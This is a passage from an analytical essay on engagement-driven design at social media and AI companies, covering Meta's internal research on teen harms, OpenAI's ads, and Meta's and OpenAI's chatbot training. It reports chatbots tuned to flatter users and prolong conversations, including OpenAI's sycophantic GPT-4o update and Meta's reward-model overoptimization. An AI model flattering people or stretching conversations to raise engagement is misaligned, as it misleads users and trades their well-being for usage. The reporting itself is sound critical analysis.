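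Hitzig adds that the erosion may already have begun, citing reports that OpenAI optimizes for daily active users, "likely by encouraging the model to be more flattering and sycophantic". The "likely" is needed because the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is evidence that OpenAI selected models by how well they retained users, not that it deliberately tried to make the model flatter people. The update also came out nine months before OpenAI announced any ads, so advertising did not create the incentive, though it may strengthen it.

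Hitzig also argues that companies can forgo ads without excluding people who cannot pay. The top subscriptions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cost $200 to $250 a month when she wrote. She suggests that businesses using AI to do work people once did should pay a surcharge that funds free access, as American phone companies help pay for rural service. If ads stay, she wants a board with independent experts and users' representatives to have binding authority over which conversations advertisers may target. She also proposes placing users' data in a trust or cooperative that must act in their interests.

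OpenAI's public defense that month was a response to its rival Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, which had run Super Bowl commercials in which ads interrupt private conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI "would obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them". According to AIChief's *OpenAI COO expect an evolving ad strategy*, he also called Anthropic dishonest, accused it of selling an expensive product to rich people, and argued that ads let OpenAI offer AI to everyone. The argument about access is serious, and Hitzig also cares about access, but it does not address her prediction that the rules will weaken as the revenue grows.

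In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. It published no figures, and six weeks is too short to test a prediction about gradual change. The NYU center also points out that outsiders cannot inspect how OpenAI trains its models, so they cannot check whether answers have begun to favor a product.

### How large the business became, and what happened to the principles

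By August 31, the test was bringing in ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and had expanded to more than 40 countries. In October, it covered 83 countries and had over 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the annual rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

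These are run rates, which extend a recent period's revenue to a full year. Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so the $3 billion rate may not last. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that the whole company's run rate is about $50 billion and that OpenAI would not explain how it calculates the figure. On these numbers, ads supply 4% to 6% of revenue.

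Ad revenue of $3 billion a year comes to $2.50 for each of 1.2 billion weekly users. One Go subscriber at the American price pays $96 a year, as much as ads earn from 38 average users. For now, OpenAI gains far more from turning a free user into a subscriber than from showing that person more ads. But the average includes people who see no ads, and it could rise considerably. OpenAI also badly needs the money. It missed its internal revenue target for the end of 2026 by about 20% and expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year.

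OpenAI has not withdrawn any of the five principles. In August it repeated that ads are separate from answers, that conversations stay private and that users have control. But it did not repeat the promise about time spent in either its February post on the test or its August post. The February post has a section with the same heading, "Long-term value", but that section is about how relevant ads can help people find products. The omission is weak evidence of a change in policy, particularly as both posts refer back to the principles.

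The advertising system has changed more. Advertisers can now use custom audiences, which are groups they select in advance. They can also use a tracking pixel, which is code on their own websites that records what visitors do there. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* presents better measurement as a way to judge ads by real outcomes instead of impressions alone. The company also plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users. None of this breaks a published rule, but native formats could make it harder to keep ads visibly separate from answers.

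Brockman's December memo may conflict with the promise to put trust ahead of revenue. In August, OpenAI called protecting users' trust its "North Star". In the memo, Brockman used that term for revenue and told employees to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it. He also asked them to resist pressures that get in the way of the mission, so the two statements don't necessarily contradict each other. Whether trust or revenue takes priority will depend on what managers do when a profitable change slightly lowers trust.

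### What other companies have promised

Anthropic has taken the opposite position on ads. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would give the company a reason to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic concedes that ads people choose to see might avoid some of these problems, but it expects advertising incentives to expand once a company introduces them.

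Anthropic's promise not to run ads costs it less than the same promise would cost OpenAI, because Claude has far fewer free users and Anthropic sells heavily to businesses. Even without ads, the incentives created by subscriptions and billing by use remain. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so public shareholders now have an interest in the promise too.

Google has moved closer to putting ads in Gemini. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then led Google's AI laboratory, said there were no plans for ads in the Gemini app. TechRadar's *We don't have any plans to do ads at the moment* quotes him saying that a universal assistant's recommendations must be "unbiased and untainted". Google could wait because ads in Search, YouTube and Maps already earn it tens of billions of dollars. Within months, Google executive Nick Fox said the company was "not ruling them out", according to Search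 Engine Land's *Google leaves door open to ads in Gemini*. Fox expected lessons from AI Mode, Google's conversational search, to carry over to Gemini. In May, Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced new ad formats for AI Mode.

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with its AI assistant to personalize ads and posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta can then earn money from a conversation even if no ad appears in it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. That would put ads much closer to the chatbot's answers than OpenAI's principles allow.

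### Which of the economic conditions hold

The mechanisms that keep harmful metrics in use on social media don't all carry over equally well to chatbots. The incentive to pad answers, for example, depends on how the company earns money. A chatbot that spreads one answer over four exchanges increases use and wastes the user's time, as a padded feed does. If users pay a flat fee, this also wastes the company's computing, unless the extra exchanges make users less likely to cancel. If the company sells advertising, each exchange is another chance to show an ad.

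People could easily overrate an ad placed directly under advice they trust, although a clear label may prevent this. Naïve users make the same mistake in the advertising model of Acemoglu and colleagues. ChatGPT's subscription plans may add to the harm if the people most wary of ads pay to avoid them, because that would separate naïve users from sophisticated ones. Nobody has published an estimate of how many ChatGPT users misjudge its ads, so the size of this effect is unknown.

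Chatbots are much less likely than social media to create collective traps. A student who quits ChatGPT doesn't lose touch with friends, and people can use two chatbots at once. Someone who regrets using a chatbot can usually stop without persuading anyone else to.

Stored memory may keep people in a different way, because a chatbot that remembers someone's projects, health and writing style gives better answers than it could without that knowledge, and a rival starts with none of it. Suppose a competing chatbot would be worth $3 a month more to a user, but teaching it what the old one knows would take four hours, which the user values at $15 each. Switching would cost $60 in time and take 20 months to pay off, so many people would not bother. Their current provider could let its product get slightly worse without losing them. Memory also grows with use, so each visit makes leaving a little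 harder.

This kind of lock-in is easier to escape than the kind created by a network of friends. A user can switch without anyone else having to switch too, and a tool that moved memories from one chatbot to another would remove most of the effort. Memory is also useful in its own right, so high retention among people with long chat histories doesn't show that they are trapped.

Weak network effects make it easier for users to leave, so a company that stops tuning its chatbot for return visits may lose them faster. This adds to the pressure to keep tuning. But users can also leave because a product has become worse. Forlini reports that Google's Neon model was gaining market share on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, shortly after several early testers had criticized GPT-6.2. Developers can compare models on the same task and see which one fails.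 People who use a chatbot for comfort or advice have a harder time noticing when its answers become less good for them, so competition protects them less.

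## What social media companies' own research found

Economic models can explain why a company might keep a harmful metric, but not what its managers knew or how they made decisions. Internal documents provide some evidence of both. The most detailed ones come from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until 2021.

These documents became public in two main ways. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, disclosed a large set to Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the press. In November 2025 American school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google quoted many more in a brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). The judge has since refused to dismiss one district's claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026).

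Both selections of documents favor Meta's critics. Haugen wanted to expose the company, and the districts' lawyers want to win their case. The lawyers often quote only a phrase from a long document. They emphasize a chat in which a Meta researcher wrote "IG is a drug" and a colleague replied that they were basically pushers. The researcher testified that the remark was sarcastic, according to a Politico story summarized in *Meta allegedly buried internal research on social media harms*. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, says the lawsuit relies on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that the underlying documents were not public at the time. Test results and recorded decisions deserve more weight than chat messages because they are harder to take out of context.

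### The 2018 change to Facebook's feed

During 2017, people commented on, liked and reshared Facebook posts less than before, and wrote fewer posts of their own. Meta's staff never quite worked out why, and worried that users might eventually leave. In January 2018, Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favor posts that start conversations. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being and predicted that they would spend less time on Facebook. But *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on Haugen's documents, reports that the company also wanted to reverse the fall in engagement.

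The new measure, Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI), gave points for each response to a post:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained about five different words. The company could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. These details come from Metz's CNN article, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, which reported that a reply to an event invitation earned 15 points, while the Journal reported 30.

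If responses from friends counted in full, a friend's like earned one point, while a five-word insult from a stranger earned nine (30 × 0.3). The formula gave strangers' responses less weight but did not distinguish between kind and hostile comments.

Meta chose the weights in little more than a month. Its staff asked over 69,000 people in five countries which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. People cared more about who responded than about how, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. The staff also studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and estimated how much more people would post as a result. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting, which is itself a form of engagement. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the research seemed quite limited, since the internal account mentions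 no questions about the content of the posts and comments.

Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users, while time on the platform declined. According to a later internal note cited by CNN, time spent looking at the feed rose during 2018. Both can be true, because people also spend time on other parts of Facebook, but it is unclear how much the company gave up. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse.

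Staff soon suspected that the formula rewarded anger. In November 2018 a researcher found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers and websites got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. In April 2019 two colleagues reported that a Polish party's social media team had gone from making half its posts negative to 80%, and that the team blamed the change in the feed. Neither finding proves that the formula caused the anger, since shocking news may attract both clicks and angry comments, and a party has an interest in blaming Facebook for its own attacks. But data scientists at the company also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the formula promoted.

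They proposed removing the extra credit that the formula gave a post if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share it or comment on it. Removing this credit for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content in early tests, and Meta made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other topics. According to her memo, he was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Meta had introduced MSI in the name of well-being and was now using it as a criterion for launching fixes to the side effects of that measure.

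Stone replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is true, but the staff had made the narrower claim that the feed gave publishers and parties a reason to be nastier. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any ranking system in some way and that the company had a team to limit the damage.

### What Instagram asked teenagers

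Haugen's disclosures included 19 internal studies relevant to teenagers' mental health. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, lists their methods, which range from conversations with a few teenagers to surveys of tens of thousands of people.

| Study | Participants | One finding |
|---|---|---|
| Teen mental health, October 2019 | Focus groups in Los Angeles and London; survey of 2,503 people | Most teenagers said Instagram was good for their mental health, but one in five said it made them feel worse about themselves |
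| Hard life moments, November 2019 | 22,410 users in six countries | Instagram makes body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls |
| Body image, March 2020 | 15 people in focus groups and 10 who kept diaries | Participants found social comparison worse on Instagram than on other apps |
| Appearance comparison, February 2021 | 50,590 people in ten countries | 48% of teenage girls often or always compared their appearance with others', against 33% of all users |

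The "one in three" figure, which became the best-known result, records what girls themselves thought Instagram did to them. A similar finding, worded more narrowly, appears on another internal slide, quoted in the school districts' brief: 32% of teenage girls said Instagram deepened bad feelings they already had about their bodies. Neither version means that Instagram gave a third of all girls a body image problem, and a survey cannot show how the same girls would have felt without the app.

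A stronger study combined survey answers from about 100,000 people with records of what they had seen. Those who saw more fashion posts, selfies and posts with very many likes compared themselves with others more negatively, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. But people prone to such comparisons may seek out those posts.

Meta also studied what it called problematic use, meaning use that people felt unable to control and that damaged their sleep, work or relationships. In 2018 it surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users and classed 3.1% as having severe problems. In 2019 it revised the questions, surveyed 42,000 people in several countries, and arrived at 12.5%. The company published the 3.1% as an upper bound and, according to the brief, never disclosed the second result. The published "upper bound" depended heavily on how the researchers defined a problem. Because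 the questions and countries had changed, the two results do not show that the problem quadrupled in a year.

After the 2021 leak, Meta released some of the slides with notes that played down the findings. Several of the researchers were privately furious, and one later testified that the notes made it sound "like I was just guessing". The company had a point, since surveys like these cannot establish causation the way experiments can. But Meta had already run two relevant experiments.

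### Project Daisy

Many teenagers told Instagram's researchers that they worried about how many likes their posts would get. Project Daisy tested a version of the app that hid like counts from everyone except the person who had posted. Instagram gave it to 12% of its monthly users for six weeks in November and December 2019. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms* reproduces the results:

| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
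|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% | ±0.9 |
| Ad clicks | −0.92% | ±0.30 |
| Daily users | −0.09% | ±0.07 |
| Time spent, all users | −0.29% | ±0.24 |
| Time spent, teenagers | −0.19% | ±0.49 |

In a separate A/B test, Instagram surveyed users about their experience, including about 2,700 younger users in each group. By the seventh week, younger users with hidden like counts compared their likes with other people's less often, scoring 2.44 against 2.64 for those who still saw the counts. But they felt no better when looking at their feeds (3.51 against 3.52). A later study estimated that hiding the counts reduced negative social comparison by 2%.

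Daisy therefore made likes matter less, as intended, but had no visible effect on how people felt about their feeds. The lawyers describe it as a proven gain for well-being, which is more than these results show. Some employees did consider it one of the best-supported improvements available, and complained that the company set too high a standard for such changes.

The standard was also hard to meet because Meta measured engagement more precisely than well-being. Its test included 12% of all users, enough to detect a loss of one daily user in a thousand. But it asked only a few thousand people about their well-being, so it could easily have missed a small benefit. The hypothetical launch decision had the same imbalance.

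The researchers leaned toward launching Daisy on Instagram in March 2020 but called it "a judgment call". One argument in favor was that politicians, journalists and academics had welcomed the idea. They advised against launching it on Facebook, where the test in Australia suggested that older users cared little about likes.

Instagram did not launch Daisy that March. Zuckerberg had written that he was unconvinced a full launch would be positive, and an internal document described Daisy as "pretty negative to FB metrics". A later memo gave the options of launching Daisy with further adjustments or blocking it because it had missed commercial targets, including revenue. A former employee told the Shorenstein researchers that nothing that affected ad revenue that much would pass without approval from senior executives, "namely Mark".

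In May 2021 Instagram gave users the option to hide like counts. It said that some people found hiding the counts helpful, while others found it annoying because they used the counts to see what was popular. The tests support this explanation, since users with hidden counts found it harder to identify popular posts. But the explanation does not establish whether counts should be hidden by default, and the default mattered a great deal because so few people change their settings.

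### Project Mercury

In late 2019, Meta's researchers designed an experiment that would ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who carried on as usual. They hired the survey firm Nielsen and planned to combine questionnaires with records of what people did on the apps and on their phones. One planning document described the design as much better than existing outside research.

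In a pilot study, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project. According to the brief, the recorded reason was that participants' answers reflected the "existing media narrative" about the company. Nick Clegg, who ran its public policy, asked whether media coverage could explain the whole effect. One employee wrote that the study showed a causal impact on social comparison, and another worried that keeping bad results secret would look like what tobacco companies had done.

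Stone says Meta stopped the study because its method was flawed, an objection worth taking seriously. Random assignment rules out the explanation that happier people simply use Facebook less, but participants knew whether they had quit. Anyone who had read that Facebook was bad for them might expect to feel better and answer accordingly. Academic experiments of this kind have the same weakness.

But the researchers could have tried to measure this bias. They could have asked participants beforehand what they expected, then checked whether skeptics benefited too. Phone records could have shown whether people slept more. Meta abandoned the study instead of fixing it, and had a commercial reason to do so.

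Neither the size of the effect in the pilot nor the number of participants is public. Early coverage was also broader than the evidence. Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) described a finding about both apps, while the later version in Insurance Journal refers only to Facebook. A week without Facebook tests whether people feel worse with the app than without it, so it cannot show how much of the harm, if any, comes from tuning the app to engagement.

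The lawyers also accuse Meta of lying to Congress about what it knew. In December 2020, three months after the pilot results, senators asked whether Facebook could determine if heavier use by teenage girls correlated with depression or anxiety. The company answered no. The pilot result the lawyers quote is not specific to teenage girls, so it does not directly contradict this answer. But the answer was misleading, because the company had asked thousands of teenagers about their mental health and could match such responses with records of use.

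### Béjar's survey and the delay over private accounts

Most of the earlier surveys asked people how Instagram made them feel. A 2021 survey associated with Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who has testified against Meta, asked what had happened to them on Instagram in the past seven days. Nearly 250,000 users answered. According to the school districts' brief, 13% of those aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances, mostly from strangers. In that age group, 8.4% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to do so, compared with 6.7% of all respondents.

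The lawyers contrast the 6.7% with a public report in which Meta estimated that at most 0.05% of content broke its rules on suicide and self-harm. Both numbers can be accurate, though the lawyers call the public one misleading. If one post in 2,000 broke the rules and a teenager saw 1,000 randomly chosen posts in a week, the chance of seeing at least one such post would be about 39%. The 0.05% is useful for judging how well a company removes such posts, but the share of children who see them, which Meta kept private, would be more useful to a parent.

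Users' formal complaints would not have revealed the problem either. Béjar testified that only 1% of people who had a bad experience completed a report. Survey respondents may misremember the week or disagree about what counts as an advance. But even if half the teenagers who reported an advance were mistaken, more than 6% of those surveyed would still have received one within a week.

In 2019, Meta's researchers recommended that young users start with private accounts to reduce unwanted contact, after almost all participants in interviews said they should. Staff later estimated that the change would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. In August 2020, the company's policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching it. Only the growth team opposed it, because it expected to lose 2.2% of daily teenage users within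 five years. Meta did not launch the change that year because "the growth impact was too high", according to a later document.

In March 2021 Instagram began preselecting the private option for new users under 16. Existing teenage users kept their old settings, so Béjar's survey a few months later is weak evidence of whether the change worked. One employee complained that the change badly hurt teenage engagement, brought no measurable safety benefit, and existed only to keep regulators from blocking a planned Instagram for children under 13. Meta extended the private default to all teenagers in 2024. Stone calls the company's safety work "broadly effective".

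### Who decided, and by which metric

Meta employed people to look for harm, and they often found it. But they could only recommend changes, which executives weighed against engagement goals. Zuckerberg agreed in a deposition that he had told Congress three times that he did not give teams goals for increasing time spent. The brief cites several such goals, including a 12% increase in a 2016 document and an Instagram target of 40 minutes per daily user in 2023, rising to 46 in 2026. Joshua Simons, a former research scientist at Facebook, testified that teams received bonuses for significantly boosting engagement. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that people paid this way will neglect whatever the bonus doesn't reward.

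Meta had guardrail metrics, but one of them seems oddly designed because it protected teenagers less than users in general. It allowed a change to the ranking system to worsen safety measures by up to 0.24% for teenagers but only 0.1% for users in general. Meta's own expert conceded that this could plausibly protect teenagers less than it should. One innocent explanation for the looser limit is that measurements for a smaller group are less precise, so a stricter limit would block many harmless changes.

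Zuckerberg overruled Instagram's leaders on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. In October 2019 the company temporarily banned the filters and consulted 18 outside experts, most of whom favored a permanent ban. Mosseri, who was by then running Instagram, and other senior executives supported disabling them, according to *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*. Zuckerberg lifted the ban in May 2020, though he told staff not to promote the filters in Instagram's gallery. One consideration was that users might go elsewhere. Another executive objected in an email that mentioned a daughter who had been hospitalized twice, partly because of body dysmorphia, an obsession with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

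Executives could also approve a safety tool in a form that cost almost nothing. Take a Break reminds people to stop after 20 minutes on Instagram. The team was not allowed to test a version that was on by default, because leaders feared that withdrawing it later would look bad. Staff predicted that more than 99% of teenagers would not use the optional version. Similar tools reached very few people:

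| Optional tool on Instagram | Share using it |
|---|---|
| Hidden like counts | 3.48% of young users |
| Take a Break | 0.45% |
| Parental supervision | 0.38% of young users |
| Quiet Mode, which pauses notifications | 0.26% |
| Limits on comments and messages from strangers | 0.08% of young users |

When announcing Take a Break, Meta said that over 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. That may well be true, but very few teenagers set them. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, 78% of people who were offered time limits and walked through the setup used them. This suggests that use of Instagram's tools was low in large part because of how Instagram offered them, although the participants in the experiment had volunteered for a study and teenagers might be less interested.

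Competition helps explain why Meta was so reluctant to lose users. Its staff described TikTok's effect on growth among American teenagers as an existential threat, and Instagram responded in 2020 with Reels, its own feed of short videos. In the first half of 2021, Meta made more than 100 product changes, and by its own count 17 of them worsened safety or content problems. A former employee testified that nobody had tested how the changes might interact.

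The lawsuit also targets TikTok, Snap and Google's YouTube, but Insurance Journal describes the allegations against them as less detailed. The brief has about twelve pages on what Meta knew about harm, seven on TikTok, six on Snap and three on YouTube. In one TikTok document, officials boasted that the National PTA, an association of American parents and teachers that the company sponsored, would "do whatever we want going forward in the fall". An employee also testified that the guide for parents that TikTok sent to schools did not warn of harms. This evidence shows how TikTok managed its reputation, but not that it rejected a safer design because it would lower engagement. Findings about Meta cannot be assumed to apply to the other companies.

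### When Meta accepted less engagement

Meta sometimes made changes despite the risk of losing engagement. Private accounts for teenagers are the clearest example, because the growth team had estimated the loss beforehand. The 2020 fix for political and health posts is another, since Zuckerberg refused to extend it to other topics, saying it might lower MSI. In August 2021, Meta also said it was expanding tests that ranked political posts with less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share them. Backstrom explained that for such sensitive topics, the disadvantages of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits.

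The angry emoji was originally worth five points, like the other reactions. Meta cut it to 1.5 and in 2020 decided to cut it to zero. According to a planning document that Metz quotes, staff had asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

In 2018 Zuckerberg accepted a drop in time spent, but Meta was much less willing to lose daily users. When MSI turned out to reduce the number of daily Android users in India, Meta relied on it less there and recommended more videos. By that September, it was using a similar mix in 11 countries.

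Most of these concessions affected only certain topics, countries or age groups, and several came when Meta was under political pressure. This fits the model of two competing companies, in which neither will stop alone unless someone makes continuing less attractive. Concern for users may also have contributed, since many employees argued for these changes long before outsiders knew about them. But researchers recommended private accounts in 2019, and Meta took five years to give them to every teenager.

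## What AI companies' own records show

Meta's research on teenagers became public through a whistleblower and a lawsuit. The records on chatbots are fewer and more varied. They include a technical paper Meta published, OpenAI's account of a failed update, newspaper reports based on interviews with OpenAI employees, and a planning document leaked from Microsoft. Companies tend to publish their successes, and people who leak documents are often unhappy with what they saw, so neither kind of record gives a balanced picture.

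### How Meta trained its characters to be engaging

The companion app Chai was an early example of tuning a chatbot for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), a paper by Chai's researchers, describes training a reward model on users' behavior. The app generated several replies to each message and used the reward model to filter out the weaker ones. Chai reported that this made conversations longer and brought more users back.

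Meta's method, CharacterFlywheel, goes further because it changes the chatbot itself instead of only choosing among its replies. Meta uses it for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues say their goal is to raise engagement, and they contrast these characters with assistants such as ChatGPT, which people expect to be knowledgeable and truthful. The team built 15 versions, repeating the same cycle each time. It developed the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by spring 2025.

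The cycle begins with real conversations. Software removes those that raise privacy or safety problems, drops near-duplicates, and then applies quotas. At least 10% of the sample must be opening exchanges, because first impressions matter. No single character may supply more than 3% of the sample. The team also balances short and long conversations to serve both newcomers and what it calls "power user retention".

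Trained annotators then read a character's description and the conversation so far, and rank alternative replies by how engaging they are. They also mark replies that refuse a harmless request or repeat a stock phrase, and rewrite poor ones. Engineers discard pairs in which one reply is much longer or has many more emojis, because a reward model trained on them could learn to score replies higher just for length or emojis.

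From these rankings, the engineers train a reward model of the kind OpenAI uses. "Engaging" is a vague quality. In one experiment, training raised a reward model's accuracy in predicting a single annotator's choice from 59% to only about 60%. When three annotators all agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to 71%.

A second group of models predicts what users will do after a reply. The team tried predicting whether users would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write feedback. In the end it used only the thumbs-up prediction and the probability that the user continues, written p(continue). Of all the training signals, p(continue) is the closest to engagement.

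These predictions affect the chatbot through rejection sampling. For each sampled message, a model writes several replies, and the best one joins the training examples if it scores above a set threshold. Suppose someone writes that they had an awful day at work. One reply sympathizes and wishes them a good night's rest. It scores 0.70 on annotator preference and has a 50% chance of getting an answer. Another sympathizes and asks what the boss did this time. It scores 0.68 and has an 80% chance of an answer. The first reply scores higher on preference alone. If the engineers add 0.2 × p(continue), where p(continue) is the chance of an answer, the second scores higher, 0.84 to 0.80, and training favors replies that ask such questions. These numbers are invented because Nie and colleagues don't publish how they combine the scores.

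The chatbot first learns to imitate the chosen replies. It then goes through a small round of corrections for safety and style, followed by reinforcement learning with the reward model. The team decided against using predicted user actions directly in this last stage. It had noticed that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so a chatbot trained on thumbs-up would learn to flatter. People also rarely reward a clarifying question, even when it is the best reply.

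### What the tests measured

Each new version then went through a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of users in each group. Meta measured two kinds of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days on which people used the characters. With *n* users, *D* days in the test, and *dᵢ* days of use by user *i*:

breadth = (d₁/D + d₂/D + … + dₙ/D) / n

Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the characters at all. With *Sᵢ* as the total use by user *i*:

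depth = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / (number of users with S above zero)

The paper does not define total use exactly, but an appendix gives "total sends" (presumably messages sent) as an example. For both measures, the paper reports the lift, which is the percentage by which the new version's group exceeds the old version's.

Depth can be misleading by itself. Suppose three people have access to the characters for a week. One chats every day and sends 70 messages, another sends two messages on a single day, and the third sends none. Breadth is 38% and depth is 36 messages. If the second person stops using the characters, breadth falls to 33% but depth rises to 70, although nobody is chatting more. Depth is therefore informative only if breadth has not fallen.

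The table gives the lifts for all eight public versions, with approximate 95% margins of error. The last two columns show how often the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's, first on users' conversations and then on conversations from internal testing.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred, users | Preferred, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
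| 9 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±4.0) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues' figures show that six of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth, although they write that seven did. Both gains are too large to be plausibly due to chance in only four of the six (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14). If all the gains lasted, they would still add up to about 21% more breadth and 74% more depth, even after version 12's loss.

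Version 12 failed because training pushed the chatbot too hard toward replies that the reward model scored highly. On users' conversations, the reward model rated the new replies better 70.7% of the time, more than for any other version. On internal conversations, it rated them better only 43.7% of the time. Users also sent fewer messages or otherwise engaged less. The chatbot had learned to produce replies unlike those the annotators had ranked, and the reward model's scores for such replies were unreliable.

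The team now treats a large gap between the two figures as a warning and wants both to stay below 65%. It reports that later versions stuck to this limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on users' conversations and had the largest gain in breadth. The gap therefore seems a better warning sign than the limit. The new rules protect engagement from a faulty reward model, but they wouldn't catch a version that raised engagement and left people worse off.

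### Whether anyone measured well-being

The paper lists well-being as one of the characters' purposes, along with entertainment and social connection, but reports no measure of it. It includes no survey of satisfaction, loneliness or regret, no data on sleep or time with friends, and no separate results for teenagers or the heaviest users. Meta did check its models for unsafe content, and released only those that passed automated tests and attempts by testers to provoke bad behavior. Such checks can catch a dangerous reply, but they can't show whether someone is spending too much of the evening with a chatbot whose replies are all pleasant.

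Some of the changes very likely helped users. Earlier versions often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi, and Meta cut that failure from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult set of test conversations. Characters also became better at staying in the roles their creators gave them. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, improvements like these correspond to the better feed, which people use more because they get more out of it.

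Other changes are harder to judge. Version 10 could send pictures unprompted during a chat, which the team calls the main reason for its gain in breadth. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in the first version to 63% in the eighth. The more positive replies might be welcome cheerfulness or might be flattery, and the paper's results don't show which.

Meta may have studied its chatbot users' well-being without publishing the results. If it did not, it investigated its chatbots less than it investigated hiding like counts on Instagram in 2019, when it at least surveyed users about how they felt. A seven-day test is also too short to show whether people come to depend on a character.

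### OpenAI learns to count visits

ChatGPT began as a research demonstration, and OpenAI initially had little interest in how often people used it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that this changed in early 2023. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, had OpenAI hire an audience measurement company to track use by the hour, day, week and month. Turley recalls that the idea was controversial because colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important metric.

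According to a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, OpenAI was also training its models on users' choices between two replies. ChatGPT asked for these choices millions of times a day, and staff called the training method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

The method helped make GPT-4o, the default model from May 2024, very popular. Early versions trained heavily this way did not do much better on OpenAI's tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models and choose one. One person who worked on the model said the effect on daily active users was "like a 'wow' bump". In staff meetings, executives praised the model's contribution to daily use, which employees could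 follow on internal dashboards. Some employees warned that relying too much on users' choices could make the model unsafe.

A dashboard is weaker evidence than an A/B test because ChatGPT was growing quickly for many reasons. Even so, the account suggests that training a chatbot to win approval for individual replies can also raise return visits. OpenAI could then increase engagement without using it as a training signal.

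### The April 2025 update

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept a handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. One version, HH, stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred it and came back to it more often. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried it. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH felt off, that it sounded too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

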